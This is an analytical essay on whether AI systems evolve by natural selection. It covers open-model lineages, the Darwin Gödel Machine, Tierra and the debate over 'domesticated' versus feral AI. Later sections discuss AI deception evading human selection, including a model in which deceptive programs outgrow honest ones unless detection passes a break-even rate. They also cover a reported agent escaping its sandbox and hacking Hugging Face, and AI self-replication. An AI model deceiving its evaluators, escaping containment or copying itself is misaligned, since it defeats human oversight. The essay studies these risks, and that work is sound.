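A laboratory's successive models form a sequence with few members at any one time, and such a sequence can change a great deal without selection among contemporaries. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes today's large language models as showing "persistence without descent". He compares retraining, which preserves improvements a system has acquired, to Lamarckian inheritance, but the system does not reproduce. Boudry and Friederich similarly point out that GPT-4 did not bring about GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making varied copies of itself.

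All the laboratories' models together form a larger population with fierce competition, but parentage is less clear because the laboratories borrow from one another. Success also depends on more than a model's quality, since a model that comes preinstalled on millions of phones has an advantage that a better model from a small company lacks. Godfrey-Smith thinks Darwinian accounts of culture work less well where some people have much more power than others.

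### Families of open models

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and adjust them, and the adjusted model then has a clear parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped these relationships among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. One family, descended from an IBM model, had 147 members over five generations. The IBM model had eighteen children, only two of which had children of their own. Some lines in the dataset ran to nearly 40 generations.

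To measure inheritance, the researchers treated each model's metadata, such as its license, languages and task, as a kind of DNA. They compared these terms between pairs of models, concentrating on fine-tuned models (ones that somebody trained further for a particular purpose). As expected, relatives were much more alike than random pairs, but siblings were more alike than parent and child.

If changes were random, two children of the same parent should end up further from each other than from the parent. Siblings can be closer to each other only if they tend to change in the same way, for instance if the parent lists many languages and both children list only English. Some of this similarity may come from how models are tagged, since fine-tuned siblings both carry a tag naming their shared parent, which the parent does not carry. But Laufer and colleagues found similar general patterns in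 the text of model cards, the documents that describe each model.

They also tracked individual traits. The license changed in about 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, and 84% of those changes followed a single order, broadly from restrictive or commercial licenses to permissive ones. The task changed in 23% of cases. Models moved from supporting many languages towards English alone, and a child's model card was on average about half as long as its parent's.

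Laufer and colleagues attribute these trends to "environmental pressures", which suggests selection. But their comparison of children with their parents shows strong transmission bias, because the Price equation assigns a consistent difference between parent and child to the transmission term. The study leaves the strength of selection open, since measuring it would require checking whether models with, say, permissive licenses have more children.

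The traits are also mostly metadata labels, such as licenses. A fine-tuned model starts with all its parent's weights and may behave much like its parent even when its license differs, so behavior could be inherited faithfully even where metadata is not. To test Hendrycks's argument, one would want to measure deception or resistance to shutdown in each model in the same family trees.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

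The Darwin Gödel Machine is named partly after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs can't be found in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes instead. It starts with one coding agent, a language model with a tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents. The parent examines the logs of its own benchmark tests, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which produces a new agent with the same language model. The system adds the new agent to the archive if it can still edit code and discards it otherwise.

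The researchers decide what counts as fitness through a selection rule that the agents cannot alter. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its score on a set of coding problems and falls with the number of working children it already has, but every agent in the archive has some chance.

The best agent's score on the benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired finer editing tools and had started making several attempts and choosing the best. The improvements also transferred between benchmarks, since the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score.

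Fidelity is high here because a child begins with its parent's whole codebase. Reproduction depends largely on how well an agent codes. Continuity is moderate because only 51.3% of new agents in the SWE-bench run could still edit code. Competition is weak because the archive never removes a working agent to make room for another. All the agents descend from one founder and share one language model, so much of what makes them capable does not vary.

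Related systems differ in who or what controls the process. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure for whole clades (an ancestor and its descendants). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be edited. Editing that procedure affects which variants appear. An agent that could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents could give itself offspring without getting better at coding.

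### Tierra

Thomas Ray, who built Tierra, did not want to score his programs. He thought selection by preset criteria could never be as creative as natural selection, because organisms under preset criteria "are not free to invent their own fitness functions". So he wrote one program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself, and put it in a memory block that held 60,000 instructions. Programs needed processor time and memory to reproduce. When the memory was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper started deleting programs, generally the oldest, though programs that made errors moved up the queue. Ray still had some influence over selection, since his rule for sharing processor time could favor large or small programs.

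Random bit flips supplied the variation. Usually one bit flipped for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 3% to 8% of copies of the original program contained an error. Bits also flipped at random throughout the memory, and instructions occasionally executed incorrectly.

The best-known result began with a single flipped bit. Tierran programs locate code by searching for short marker patterns, and this flip turned the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end. The program therefore measured itself as 45 instructions long and produced offspring without a copying routine. These offspring could not reproduce alone, but programs in Tierra can run one another's code, so they reproduced as parasites, using their neighbors' copying routines. In Godfrey-Smith's terms, a fairly simple reproducer had given rise to a scaffolded one.

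Parasite-resistant programs of 79 instructions then evolved, and some parasites evolved ways around the resistance. Hyper-parasites evolved later. When a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor and made it copy the hyper-parasite instead. This drove the parasites extinct. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved next, followed by cheats that exploited the groups. Within the first 100 million instructions, which took about eight hours on Ray's laptop, around a dozen size classes of program coexisted in memory. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts that Ray had expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened, but got complex ecologies the first time Tierra ran without crashing.

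Tierra comes nearest to the paradigm corner because its programs vary, copy themselves faithfully and compete for space once the memory is full. Location matters somewhat, since a parasite needs a host within a few hundred instructions. Ray had to design for continuity because almost any change to ordinary machine code breaks the program, which is also why he thought computer viruses were unlikely to evolve. He made a language of only 32 instructions so that useful changes would be more likely, but four out of five mutations to an instruction in a marker still destroy the marker.

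Ray admitted that the results fell far short of the Cambrian explosion, in which most major groups of animals appeared. A population can evidently score well on the five parameters without evolving anything as complex as an eye, at least in a small world where programs can do little except copy themselves and exploit each other.

### Mutation, borrowing and leaps

Boudry and Friederich give several reasons to think that AI evolution is far from paradigmatic. One is that nobody has said where the mutations will come from. In cells with a nucleus, DNA copying makes at most about one error per ten billion base pairs. AI variants might also arise from copying errors, or designers might introduce them on purpose, but Hendrycks doesn't specify which, or whether the changes would be small or large.

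The source of variation differs between particular AI populations. In Tierra it is random errors, in open models it is people fine-tuning them for a purpose, and in the Darwin Gödel Machine it is agents that study their own failures. Boudry and Friederich think that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct it. This sounds plausible, since a designer who always knew the right change would produce no worse variants for selection to remove.

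But the Darwin Gödel Machine shows that informed variation can still need a lot of selection. Zhang and colleagues ran a version without the archive, in which each agent descended from the latest working one. Its agents still proposed changes deliberately, but it made no progress on Polyglot and reached only 23% on SWE-bench, compared with 39.7% when the best agent was always the parent and 50% with the full method. In that experiment, choosing among many possible parents accounted for most of the improvement. A stronger language model might propose better changes and need less selection, so the result may not hold for current models.

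Another reason is horizontal transmission, the passing of traits between contemporaries. Laboratories adopt one another's methods from papers and shared code, which makes lines of descent harder to separate. Drexler contrasts this with biology, where bats will never get the wings that birds evolved. Godfrey-Smith similarly says that the Darwinian pattern vanishes from culture once people combine too many sources and handle them too intelligently.

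This objection is strong for the leading laboratories' models. It is weaker for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where each agent's code is a modified version of one parent's, and for fine-tuned open models, where merges of two or more parents are much rarer than other kinds of descent. Hugging Face's records would not show, however, whether a developer had copied an idea without copying the weights. Borrowing also doesn't always prevent selection from working. Bacteria often exchange genes, including genes for antibiotic resistance, and resistance still spreads because resistant bacteria survive treatment. Selection on a borrowed trait depends on whether the trait stays with its new owner long enough to affect how that owner reproduces.

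Boudry and Friederich also expect AI to change by large, designed leaps, while organisms mostly change by small steps. Training a new flagship model from scratch is such a leap, but fine-tuning an existing one usually isn't. Tierra's parasite complicates the contrast, because flipping one bit removed almost half of a program and created a new way of life. Boudry and Friederich allow for such cases in biology, where a single mutation can add a limb. Large random leaps are usually harmful. When engineers understand what they are changing, they can skip intermediate versions that would have failed, and the result then owes more to the engineers than to selection.

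So their low ranking is about right for flagship models but too low for some smaller populations. However, Tierra's programs, the most Darwinian of the five, have almost no intelligence, which makes them the least like the AIs that worry Hendrycks.

### Humans and AI as one individual

Rainey asks when a human and an AI *together* could become a new Darwinian individual, as two microbes once merged to form the ancestor of animal and plant cells. Human-AI pairs would have to reproduce as pairs, vary, differ in reproductive success and have offspring pairs that resemble them.

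Rainey considers three ways this might happen. AI systems that persist without reproducing could change which humans do well, but on their own they would not create lineages of human-AI pairs. AIs that reproduce independently could form partnerships with humans, although the partners' interests might conflict. He thinks the clearest candidate is AI that children inherit. If institutions gave every child an AI derived from the ones their parents used, and it kept what those AIs had learned, the human-AI pairs would have parents and offspring. A stable rule of transmission would be enough for this, so AI would not have to enter the human genome.

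Human-AI pairs today look more like acacias and their ants, which live closely together but have to find each other again each generation. Children mostly get their assistants from companies, and people change assistants far more often than they have children. Rainey points out that some devices and settings already pass from parents to children, but this is far from reliable inheritance.

His example of businesses seems more realistic, because it does not depend on human generations. Firms vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce. If a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge were all in a portable AI system, somebody could copy the system and recruit new staff around it, and the new firm would resemble the old one. Competition would then favor the firms that produced the most new firms like themselves, and firms would tend to hire and keep people who followed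 the AI's instructions. Rainey compares the position humans might end up in to that of mitochondria, which descend from free-living bacteria and now supply energy to cells that the nucleus largely controls.

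## Whether selection by humans prevents selfish AI

Hendrycks's lions and cuckoos evolved without anyone choosing which of them should breed. Dogs also evolved by selection, but people did much of the selecting, and many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich build their main objection to Hendrycks on this difference:

1. Breeding meets the Lewontin conditions, so it is natural selection in the broad sense that Hendrycks uses.
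2. Breeding can produce docile animals, so natural selection in this sense does not always favor selfishness.
3. Selfishness is the expected result of *blind* selection, in which no agent with foresight chooses what reproduces. In the wild, staying alive and getting resources help almost any animal to leave descendants.
4. People decide which AIs to build, approve and release, so selection among AIs is not blind.
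5. The fact that AIs meet the Lewontin conditions is therefore no reason to expect selfish ones.

If this is right, Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on Lewontin's broad sense to show that AIs will evolve, and on the narrower sense, in which selection is blind, to predict that they will be selfish.

The first step follows Darwin, who opened *On the Origin of Species* with breeders before turning to nature. The second step allows for vicious breeds, such as dogs bred to fight, because the outcome depends on what the breeders want. The fourth step relies on defining domestication as human control over which individuals reproduce. Most house cats choose their own mates, so biologists often regard them as only partly domesticated. By that definition, AIs are more domesticated than cats. Even when developers let a program breed candidate solutions to a problem, they start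 the process, stop it and decide what to do with the results.

The objection shows that selfishness doesn't follow from the Lewontin conditions. It doesn't settle what AIs will be like, which depends on what people select for and how well they can do it. Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army that selected AIs for lethality would have fully domesticated and very dangerous AIs, much as an American Bully XL dog can be dangerous even to its owner.

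### Is directedness one of Godfrey-Smith's parameters?

Boudry and Friederich say the most important way AI evolution is likely to differ from paradigm cases is in its directedness, the degree to which intelligent agents steer it. Directedness is not among Godfrey-Smith's five parameters or his 2007 conditions.

The idea comes from Daniel Dennett, who in 2017 used Godfrey-Smith's spaces to describe how human culture has become less Darwinian. Dennett's axes run from bottom-up to top-down design, from random generation to directed search, and from little comprehension to a lot. Superstitions that people pick up without thinking belong near the bottom-up, random, low-comprehension corner, while a legal code that experts draft and revise belongs near the opposite corner.

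Godfrey-Smith called his list incomplete, so it is fair to add directedness as an axis. But it covers both where variants come from and who chooses among them. Dennett's contrast between random generation and directed search is about where variants come from, while the domestication argument depends mainly on who chooses.

A breeder's choices need not lower any of Godfrey-Smith's five scores. A population of pedigree dogs can have faithful heredity, plenty of variation and strong competition to breed, and reproductive success can depend on the dogs' own features. It could be fairly close to a paradigm Darwinian population and still evolve towards docility. So the domestication argument works even if AI evolution is strongly Darwinian, as long as the people selecting want docile AIs and can get them.

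### Competition among the breeders

In his appendix, Hendrycks gives two reasons why human selection may not protect us from selfish AI. One is that competition constrains the people doing the selecting. In his scenario, for example, an executive relaxes supervision to keep up with rivals.

Boudry and Friederich respond with the examples of two other dangerous technologies, aviation and nuclear energy. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie in 1988, the security failures that came to light led to costly settlements and helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear safety standards rose, although critics had predicted that the race to build cheap reactors would erode them. Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting the accidents.

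These examples show that competition and safety are compatible when customers, regulators and courts punish unsafe companies. They don't show what competition does without that pressure, and the nuclear industry is a particularly poor test because some analysts think its regulators have gone too far. Hendrycks could accept both examples. He wants governments to regulate AI as they regulate aviation, but he points out that aviation's rules followed fatal accidents. He doesn't want to wait for similar disasters in AI.

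Boudry and Friederich discuss two ways AI might be harder to regulate. First, engineers can list the main ways a reactor fails, but an AI with thousands of uses can fail in ways nobody has listed. They reply that many uses also mean many rounds of testing, and they see no reason why testing would favor selfishness. Second, AI systems are opaque, even to their designers. They reply that plants and animals were also opaque to breeders who knew nothing of DNA, yet breeding was not blind. That seems right, but their own example also shows that people can select with foresight and still get a trait they never wanted. Potato breeders sometimes got poisonous potatoes because a dormant gene became active again.

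### Selection for deception

Hendrycks's other reason is that deceptive agents can evade selection. An AI that understands how people choose among AIs might hide traits that would count against it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would need many generations of AIs, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing the trend and selecting effectively against it, and Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect that.

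The charge of circularity is fair when the argument assumes an AI that schemes to survive, because such an AI is already selfish. But an AI can mislead people without already being selfish, for example when training rewards flattery.

Harris offers a mathematical version of this worry. In his model AIs design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get. That makes it a model of breeding, although the breeders don't control which variants appear. The possible programs form an endlessly branching tree. A program m designs the program n with probability Q_nm, and its fitness f_m is the computing power that people allocate. If y_m(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then

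y_n(t+1) = Σ_m Q_nm · f_m · y_m(t)

so each parent contributes according to how much of it there is, how well people fund it and how likely it is to design n. In standard models of mutation a lineage can return to an earlier genotype, but in Harris's tree it never does.

Average fitness need not rise, even though people fund the programs they like best. Suppose each program designs exactly one successor, always slightly worse than itself. People then have no better program to fund, so average fitness falls however carefully they choose. In a more realistic case, a lineage might have to pass through some worse designs to reach a much better one. The long-run outcome depends on how well a program's descendants do, which Harris measures with a "lineage exponent", their average growth factor per generation over the long run.

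A condition that Harris calls η-locking rules out permanent decline. It requires every program to have at least some fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. Good designs then can't disappear, and the best ones outgrow the rest. Harris proves that if there is a limit to the fitness programs can reach, average fitness converges to that limit.

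Higher fitness is welcome if fitness tracks usefulness. But Harris also considers a case in which fitness is the sum of two independently inherited parts, one due to real capability and the other due to deceiving the evaluators. Under η-locking and a fitness ceiling, both parts converge to their highest reachable values, even if the programs have no motives.

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly deception could spread. An honest program earns 8 units of computing power by doing good work. A deceptive one does equally good work and earns 2 more by impressing its evaluators. If both copy themselves faithfully, the ratio of deceptive to honest programs grows 1.25 (10/8) times each generation. Deceptive programs that start as 1% of the population make up about 47% after 20 generations and 89% after 30. A deceptive program whose work was worth only 7 units would still earn 9 in total,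 more than the honest program's 8.

The outcome reverses if people are good enough at catching deception. Suppose that in each generation they catch a quarter of the deceptive programs and give those nothing. The average deceptive program then gets 7.5 units, and the honest ones take over. With these numbers, the break-even detection rate is one in five. Boudry and Friederich's argument holds only if developers stay above the break-even rate and Hendrycks's only if they fall below it, but neither side estimates the real rate.

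Harris suggests allocating resources by automated tests instead of human judgment. This would remove the reward for fooling people, although programs could still exploit flaws in the tests. Even if programs did well on average, a single one might do enough harm to outweigh all the good ones.

The model leaves out a great deal. Its AIs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what people do, and they can't merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems. The result about deception also assumes that deceptive and honest AIs are equally good at designing capable successors. η-locking is a strong assumption too, because developers keep old models but don't usually go on giving them computing power in proportion to their past success.

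### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published *Evolvable AI*, by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels. The paper distinguishes *breeder* scenarios, in which people set the criteria of fitness and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. This is close to the distinction between domestication and blind selection, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find it less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. Boudry quotes and answers their objections in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, an essay that PNAS published in condensed form as a commentary.

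One objection to the domestication argument is that it assumes central control. Users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which open models spread, and Müller and colleagues consider this more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that selection by many people can still be breeding. Thousands of farmers and dog owners, each with their own preferences, produced medieval crops and most kinds of dog. He adds that varied preferences make it less likely that all AIs will converge on one selfish type.

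That last point holds for traits on which breeders' tastes differ, but not for a trait that helps an AI spread under almost any breeder, such as seeming more competent than it is. It also isn't enough for most breeders to be careful, since one careless breeder can keep a dangerous lineage going.

Müller and colleagues also object that later users may undo what developers select for. A company might want docility, but a social media platform may favor whatever holds people's attention, and criminals will favor skill at attack. Boudry agrees that this could do harm, but compares it to tobacco companies making cigarettes more addictive. He attributes the harm to people pursuing profit, so he sees no need to call the product selfish. He is right about the word "selfish", and the distinction affects the remedy, because governments can regulate or prosecute the people responsible. But harmful AI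 behavior is little less worrying when people have selected for it deliberately.

Their most interesting objection is that developers select AIs for cognitive capacity, and our advantage in cognitive capacity is what lets us control other species. Breeders, they argue, have selected animals for coats, milk and size, none of which helps an animal escape human control. This claim about animals is too strong, since people have also bred dogs for obedience. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding has made domesticated species *more* controllable over thousands of years.

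Boudry replies that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks greater ability must bring a desire to escape. But skill at chess wouldn't help a program that did try to escape, whereas skill at programming would. So selection for general ability needn't make AIs want to escape, but it makes any failure to select for docility more dangerous.

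In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (July 2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even with people in control, because evaluation of complex AIs will inevitably be "phenotypic", meaning that people will judge AIs by their behavior, as breeders judge animals, and may miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this is probably true and carries some risk, but points out that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genetics.

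The comparison with breeders is weaker here because every copy of a model has the same hidden flaw, while a flaw in one dog is limited to that dog. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. Ten thousand tests would have a 99% chance of missing the problem, and a billion uses would then produce about a thousand disasters.

Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it comes from evolution or from training, gives AIs leverage over people that they could use to gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they learned from human writing and continue a story about a rogue AI as readily as a romance. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps the moth's genes spread, but he sees nothing comparable in a language model, whose propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone.

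Propagation probably depends on deception wherever people choose models by how impressive their answers seem, although this is an empirical question. Boudry argued in his earlier essay that deception reduces fitness because laboratories retrain models that show it, but they can do so only when they notice the deception.

Müller and colleagues also invoke the precautionary principle and want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that precaution can itself do harm. During the pandemic, for example, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine for fear of rare blood clots, although COVID itself caused far more clots. He nevertheless accepts that catastrophic risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Since he already supports that ban, the principle matters more for the more restrictive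 proposal in the press release, absolute and complete central control over AI reproduction, which would presumably mean an end to open weights.

The April paper asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the COVID virus came from a lineage with a very long history of selection in the wild, which AI lacks. Müller and colleagues reply that they meant people knew the routes by which such viruses emerge and could have regulated those routes more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes. We can't tell from either reading of the analogy how close AI is to evolving in the wild.

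### Escaping and going feral

A reader commenting on Boudry's answer to the July reply argues that the boundary between domesticated and feral AI has already collapsed. The reader describes an agent system, driven by OpenAI models, that broke out of a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and hacked Hugging Face. Such an escape is a failure of control but not yet feral evolution. Escaped dogs form a feral population only if they breed outside human control, and that population changes by natural selection only if the pups inherit differences that affect how well they breed over many generations.

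Müller and colleagues cite work in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and other work in which they made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but it makes an ecosystem scenario possible. Copying alone wouldn't be enough for evolution. Boudry and Friederich list most computer viruses as marginal cases of Darwinian populations because they spread without any source of variation.

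Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking AI systems for five properties: autonomous replication, persistence of heritable features such as prompts or code, ways for those features to vary, selection pressures, and access to an environment such as cloud servers. An agent's escape from a test is evidence only of access to an environment. If the agent also copies itself, that is evidence of replication. Investigators would still have to check whether the copies differ, later copies inherit the differences, and some versions spread faster as a result. To help with this, Rana and Singh want developers to keep records of descent that cover things like an agent's memory and tools as well as its model.

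All sides agree that feral AIs would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks's conclusion would hold if AIs reproduced and competed for many generations without human supervision. Trying to eradicate feral AIs could make matters worse. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research explains, any imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

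AIs outside human control might still not evolve blindly. Boudry and Friederich suggest that very intelligent AIs would plan their own evolution, and ask why they would submit to a process as clumsy as blind selection. A single AI in charge of all the others might avoid it. But if many AIs each planned their own descendants, selection would still operate between them, because those whose plans produced the most copies would become more common, even if none of them had planned that outcome.

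Boudry thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe, and notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He concedes that humans are an exception, since our ancestors drove several species of large animals to extinction. But he says those animals were no match for human intelligence, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. Domesticated AIs can provide this defense only if they are roughly as capable as the feral ones and people have succeeded in breeding them to be trustworthy.
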